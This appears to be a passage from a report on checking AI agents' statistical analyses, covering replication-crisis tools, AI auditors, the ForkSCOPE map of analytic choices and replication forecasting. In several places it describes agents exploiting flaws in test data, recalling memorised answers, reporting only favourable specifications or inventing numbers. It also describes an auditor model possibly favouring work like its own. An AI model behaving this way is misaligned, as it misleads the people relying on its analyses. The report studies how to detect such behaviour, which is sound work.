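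Part of that loss comes from having to fix the maximum number of patterns in advance. An auditor who allows for 100 but tests only 20 still needs an e-value of 1,000 for a single discovery. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, bases the threshold on the number actually tested. It limits the information the search can use from earlier results to keep the guarantee valid. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

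### When test data look artificial

Shuffling every column separately produces absurd records, such as a four-year-old with a doctorate. An agent that notices might become unusually careful or decide that the file is corrupt, so the test would reveal little about how it treats real data. Shuffling only the outcome does less damage. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) used this approach in an audit of language models' errors, which kept the groups and the links between their labels intact. But if the outcome is blood pressure, it would no longer rise with age, and an agent might notice that too. Adding a column of random drug labels avoids the problem because it leaves the real columns unchanged, but it suits only questions about a treatment that could have been randomly assigned.

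Artificial data can also contain patterns that the tester didn't intend. In some of Liu's experiments, the simulated returns reused shocks from a limited pool of real market data. Some agents found the repeated sequences and used them to predict the next month's returns, which were supposed to be unpredictable. Liu based the main results on other data for this reason.

Simulated data can also be too tidy. In *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a method for finding interactions in language models' answers raised false alarms on at most 8.7% of simulated datasets with continuous scores, but on 20% when the scores were rounded to a four- or five-point scale, as in a real questionnaire.

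Real datasets have the opposite problem, because a model may have seen them in training. All 11 of Rewolinski and colleagues' datasets come from published research, and an agent that remembers the published answer can do well without analysing the data properly. Zhang and Li's agents often gave the textbook answer even when the data no longer supported it. Renaming columns helps a little. Liu went further by rescaling the predictors and sometimes reversing their signs. Liu also found that Opus could recall some historical market returns without any tools. The safest choice is a new dataset with an invented drug, because the agent can't have read about its effects.

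## Checking finished analyses with the tools of the replication crisis

When the clinic's board receives an agent's report, nobody knows whether the drug works, so the board can't directly check whether the conclusion is right. It can still check the report for impossible numbers, signs of selective reporting and flaws in the method. Researchers had the same problem during the replication crisis, often with only a published paper to work from, and they developed several tools for these checks.

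### Numbers that can't be right

The program statcheck checks p-values by recalculating them. A paper that reports a t-test normally gives the test statistic, the degrees of freedom (for two groups, the number of people minus two) and the p-value, which can be calculated from the other two. Suppose an agent writes "t(38) = 1.43, p = 0.016" about the clinic's trial. The correct p-value is 0.16, so the misplaced decimal point makes an inconclusive result look significant. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) cites research that found at least one such mismatch in about half of psychology papers. In about one paper in seven, a mismatch changed whether a result was significant.

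The original statcheck reads only results in one strict format and finds about 61% of them. Pleunes used a language model to extract the results, and it found 98.4% in papers whose web version contained all of them. Both versions can wrongly flag corrected p-values. If an agent properly multiplies a p-value of 0.03 by 12 and reports 0.36, the reported value no longer matches the test statistic.

GRIM checks averages of whole numbers. If 20 patients each rate their pain as a whole number, the average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. With 19 patients it is possible, because 66 divided by 19 rounds to 3.47, so the agent may have dropped a patient without mentioning it. The test suits small samples, because with 100 or more people every average with two decimal places is possible. Pleunes also tried to automate GRIM, but the script missed many errors,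 partly because papers often give the average and the sample size in different places.

Both tools work on a single report, but they check only arithmetic. If an agent treats 400 readings from 40 patients as 400 patients, it might report "t(398) = 3.00, p = 0.003", which statcheck would accept. A reader who knows the trial had 40 patients could catch the error from the 398 degrees of freedom. Agents also tend to copy numbers correctly from their code, as Claude did with the eye data, so anyone who has the code's output should compare the report with it first.

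### Patterns across many results

A report can have correct arithmetic and still show only the best of 20 attempts. *P-curve* looks for signs of this across many studies, using only the significant results because the others often go unpublished. If no effects are real, the significant p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, with about 20% of them below 0.01. Real effects produce more small p-values. With 80% power, about 74% of significant p-values fall below 0.01. With the 16% power of the clinic's trial, only about 33% do, so p-curve needs many more results to detect real effects in small studies.

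In *P-curve works in practice*, Simonsohn (2025), who helped invent p-curve, compares two sets of five studies. If each study has a p-value of 0.01, p-curve's combined p-value is 0.03, which suggests that selective reporting can't explain all five results. If one study has a p-value of 0.000001 and the other four have 0.045, the combined p-value is 0.68, even though that one study is overwhelming evidence of an effect. An older version of the test would have given 0.012 for the same five studies. Simonsohn prefers the newer version because a single extreme p-value may come from an error or fraud.

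*On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025) recommends against using the p-curve tests at all. One p-value just under 0.05 can cancel out several strong results. Stronger evidence can also weaken the conclusion, because p-curve excludes a study with a p-value of 0.054 but includes one with 0.049, which counts against the set. A positive result means only that at least one of the effects is real.

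Simonsohn accepts that these things can happen but considers them rare in practice. In his simulations, making every p-value slightly smaller weakened the conclusion at most 2.8% of the time. That is a fair defence against the extreme cases, but it doesn't address the kind of selection that agents make easy. Morey and Davis-Stober cite an earlier criticism by Ulrich and Miller, that the original tests don't detect when analysts run several tests and report only the smallest p-value. Suppose an agent repeatedly runs 20 independent tests on noise and reports the smallest p-value each time. About 62% of its significant p-values will be below 0.025, compared with 50% if they were evenly spread. With enough of these reports, p-curve would wrongly indicate that the false findings reflect real effects.

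*Z-curve* allows for studies with different levels of power. It converts p-values to z-scores and fits a mixture of low-power and high-power studies to the significant ones. Suppose 50 studies have 20% power and another 50 have 80%. On average, 10 of the first group and 40 of the second will be significant. If researchers repeat those 50 significant studies at the same size, they should get about 34 significant results, or 68%. Z-curve estimates this 68%, and the 50% of all the original studies that were significant. If 90% of the published results are significant but z-curve estimates 50%, many non-significant ones are probably missing.

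*Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026), on a website run by one of z-curve's inventors, points out that p-curve predicted that 91% of the Open Science Collaboration's psychology replications would succeed, but 36% did. Simonsohn blames such errors on a few studies with very high power, rather than on variation in power as such. Erik (2026), in *Concerns about the z-curve method*, a post on Gelman's blog, argues that z-curve has problems similar to p-curve's. One difficulty is that adding 100 studies of effects that don't exist to the example would cut the true share of significant results from 50% to 27.5%, but would give z-curve only about five more significant results to work with.

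Both methods need many reports on different datasets, such as a year of an agent's work for different customers. They don't work on a single report, or on 100 runs on the clinic's file, which all use the same 40 patients. If the company kept full logs, it could simply count the results that the agent left out.

### Why reading the report isn't enough

An expert reviewer can spot flaws in the method that no arithmetic check would find. But in the persona experiment by Miao and colleagues, most reports passed review despite reaching opposing conclusions. The AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and panels of three experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The AI's pass rates for opposing personas did not differ detectably.

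The reviewers saw the question, a description of the data, and a summary of the analysis about as detailed as a typical publication. They had to decide whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. The summary covered only one of the 100 specifications the agent had run, so a reviewer could correctly pass two reports with opposite conclusions.

The experts also disagreed about which reports were sound. Miao and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called AC1, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.30 between pairs of experts, which implies that two experts gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. Experts passed 69% of reports on average, and two people passing reports at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. AC1 makes the experts' agreement look stronger than this comparison does because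 its formula uses a lower rate of chance agreement when most reports pass.

The majority vote doesn't fix this. If three reviewers each passed 69% of reports at random, a majority would pass 77% of them, close to the 78% that Miao and colleagues found. A sample of 40 reports is too small to show that the experts were guessing, and they may have understood "major error" differently. But the clinic's board would learn little from hearing that two out of three experts had approved a report.

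A list of the agent's choices can still hint at whether they favoured its conclusion. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict from a description of each specification whether its estimate would be positive. Given one specification with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it would pick out the positive one 92% of the time. This figure may be somewhat too high, because near-identical specifications from the same run could appear in both the training and the test data. A reader could use such a program to check an agent's choices, but only after someone had run thousands of analyses of the same question.

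### What the full record adds

The auditor in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, had much more to work with because it read the whole transcript of each run, including the code and its output. It scored the run from 0 to 10 on 13 aspects, such as whether the agent estimated the right quantity, respected the study's design and kept its conclusion within the evidence. (The published prompt lists only 12.) If it couldn't find the reported results in the transcript, it had to give zero on every aspect, so it could catch invented numbers that look fine in a finished report.

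The auditor passed 67% of runs overall. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs by agents that were not told to search for support, and 53% to 57% of runs by agents that were. Even among agents told to produce the strongest possible support, 43% of runs passed. The estimates that passed still disagreed widely. The auditor removed many bad analyses, but it examined each run separately, and its scores did not measure how a sound analysis compared with the other sound ones.

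The auditor also made mistakes. In fewer than 1% of runs, the agent's conclusion about the hypothesis contradicted the direction of its estimate, and the auditor missed some of these errors. Bertran and colleagues fixed them with a simple program that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis. The auditor, which was itself Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected 18% of that model's runs and 48% of Qwen3 Coder's. Sonnet's analyses may have been better, but a model may also be less likely to reject work that resembles its own. Miao and colleagues reduced this risk by having an OpenAI model review Claude's analyses.

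A person could instead work with the AI. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared how well teams checked whether published social science results could be reproduced. Teams of people with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but not better than teams without AI.

### Mapping choices across many runs

Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to compare the individual choices in many analyses of the same data. They applied it to 204 agent analyses of the football data from Bertran and colleagues' experiment and 19 analyses by the original human teams. A language model first separates the lines of each script that make an analytic decision from those that don't, then matches the decisions to the written report. Next, it groups decisions that do the same thing in different words, and it places alternatives in the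 same "fork" if a competent analyst wouldn't use both in one script. For example, treating skin tone as a scale and splitting it into two groups belong to the same fork, but adjusting for a player's position and adjusting for the player's league belong to different forks because an analyst can do both.

The 223 analyses contained 3,946 decisions and 317 forks. Most forks appeared in only a few analyses. Only 17 appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses and also produced a real split among them.

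The method of calculating standard errors influenced the verdict most, nearly three times as much as any other choice. The football data have one row for each pairing of a player and a referee, so the same player appears many times. An agent that ignores this repetition makes the same mistake as one that counts ten readings from one patient as ten patients. A reviewer with little time should therefore check the standard errors first. But together the choices predicted only about 29% of the variation in verdicts and 8% of the variation in estimated odds ratios. Nobody assigned the choices at random, so some of the apparent influence of one choice may come from others that tend to accompany it.

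From the written reports alone, ForkSCOPE recovered about 64% of the decisions in the agents' scripts and 53% of those in the human teams' scripts. Only 7% to 9% of decisions weren't mentioned, so many of the others it couldn't recover were probably described too vaguely to identify. The 7% to 9% figure is uncertain, because it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different Claude model read the reports.

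The common forks are more reliable than the total of 317. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the process from scratch, all 40 forks reached by more than ten analyses appeared again. Repeated runs of the grouping step gave totals from 281 to 317. The map cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis. Its viewer shows which forks matter but hides which option moves the result in which direction, so that nobody can use it to pick the options that give the conclusion they want. So far, Balaji and colleagues have tried it on one dataset, with agents running a single model.

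### Scoring an agent against replications

For some published studies, a later replication provides something close to an answer. An auditor could use these to test whether an agent's confidence matches what happens when someone collects new data:

1. Choose claims that researchers have tried to replicate, and get the original data.
2. Give the agent the data and the question, but not the paper.
3. Ask for an estimate, an interval, a verdict, and the probability that a new study of a stated size would find a significant effect in the same direction.
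4. Compare that probability with the outcome of the replication.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

An 80% forecast that a study will replicate scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

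Existing work mostly predicts replication from papers and their details, without reanalysing the data. The Center for Open Science ran a public competition for automated methods and reported the results in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*.

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top fifth of forecasts | Replicated, bottom fifth |
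|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The forecasts clearly contain some information, but these scores are a little generous because each team could enter several models and the comparison uses whichever one scored best. The Center for Open Science wants models to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone relies on them to evaluate research.

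An agent with the original data should also have to predict replication better than a forecast based on the p-value alone. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates how large the true effects are in three fields, then calculates how often a result with a given p-value would replicate in a new study of the same size.

| Original p-value | Experimental economics | Psychology | Experimental social science |
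|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

At a p-value of 0.05, these chances are far below the observed power of 50%, because results that only just reach significance usually overstate the effect. On 70 studies with known outcomes, these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.216, slightly better than the 0.220 for prediction markets in which researchers bet on the outcomes. That difference could easily be chance, and two of the three columns are based on only about 20 studies each. But the method takes almost no effort, so if an agent's forecasts are no more accurate, its analysis of the data has added nothing useful.

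Comparing a result with a simple baseline can change how it looks. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) used models to simulate the participants in 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best model reached an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of cases in a category that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that category that are correct. If the scored category was "replicable", giving that answer for all 14 studies would score 78%.

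### Problems with the replication record

An agent's training data may include the replication results it is asked to forecast. The psychology replications of 2015 are famous, and an agent trained on reports of a failed replication can give the original finding a low probability of replicating without looking at the data. An auditor can test for this by asking for forecasts with the data withheld. If the score barely changes, the agent probably isn't using the data. The best protection is to collect forecasts before the outcomes are public.

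A failed replication is also weak evidence that an effect doesn't exist. For a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05, Vu and Faridani estimate a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero. A successful replication of the same size lowers this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because small studies often miss real effects. An auditor therefore shouldn't mark an agent wrong for claiming an effect exists just because one replication failed. It is fairer to ask the agent how likely a replication with a stated sample size is to be significant, because the agent can then account for the new study's power.

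The auditor could also avoid significance by asking the agent for a range that should contain the new estimate. The range has to be wider than a confidence interval, because both studies have sampling error. For the clinic's 4.5-point drop, a 95% range for a second trial of the same size runs from a 13-point drop to a 4-point rise. If far fewer than 95% of an agent's ranges contain the new estimates, the agent is overconfident or has not allowed for exaggeration in published results.

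Few suitable studies are available. Suppose an agent's forecasts are all 30% or 70% and perfectly calibrated, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.21. An auditor would need about 165 independent claims for an 80% chance of showing that the agent's score beats 0.25. With the 41 claims in the competition's third round, the chance is under 30%. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* covers 274 claims, but they come from only 164 papers. The same programme obtained data for 24% of a separate set of papers. At that rate, about 40 of the 164 would be usable.

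Those papers aren't a random sample either. The replicators chose only positive results, so the record can't be used to test whether an agent is right to accept a published null result. The economics replications in Vu and Faridani's analysis were all laboratory experiments, which are easier to repeat than a study of a hospital merger. Forecasting accuracy may not carry over to other kinds of study. The competition's third round used health behaviour studies instead of the social science claims in the first two, and the forecasts became less accurate. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected too many successes, since 46% of the claims replicated, compared with 55% in the round before, but 41 claims are too few to establish the cause.

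A company can partly avoid these problems by keeping its own record of its agent's forecasts. Each time the agent reports that one shop sells more than another, it can state the probability that next quarter's sales will show the same. The model can't have seen those figures in training, and they come from the kind of data the company uses. The record should also include inconclusive and null results. The company should treat forecasts about the same shops in the same quarter as related, since one bad month could make all of them wrong.
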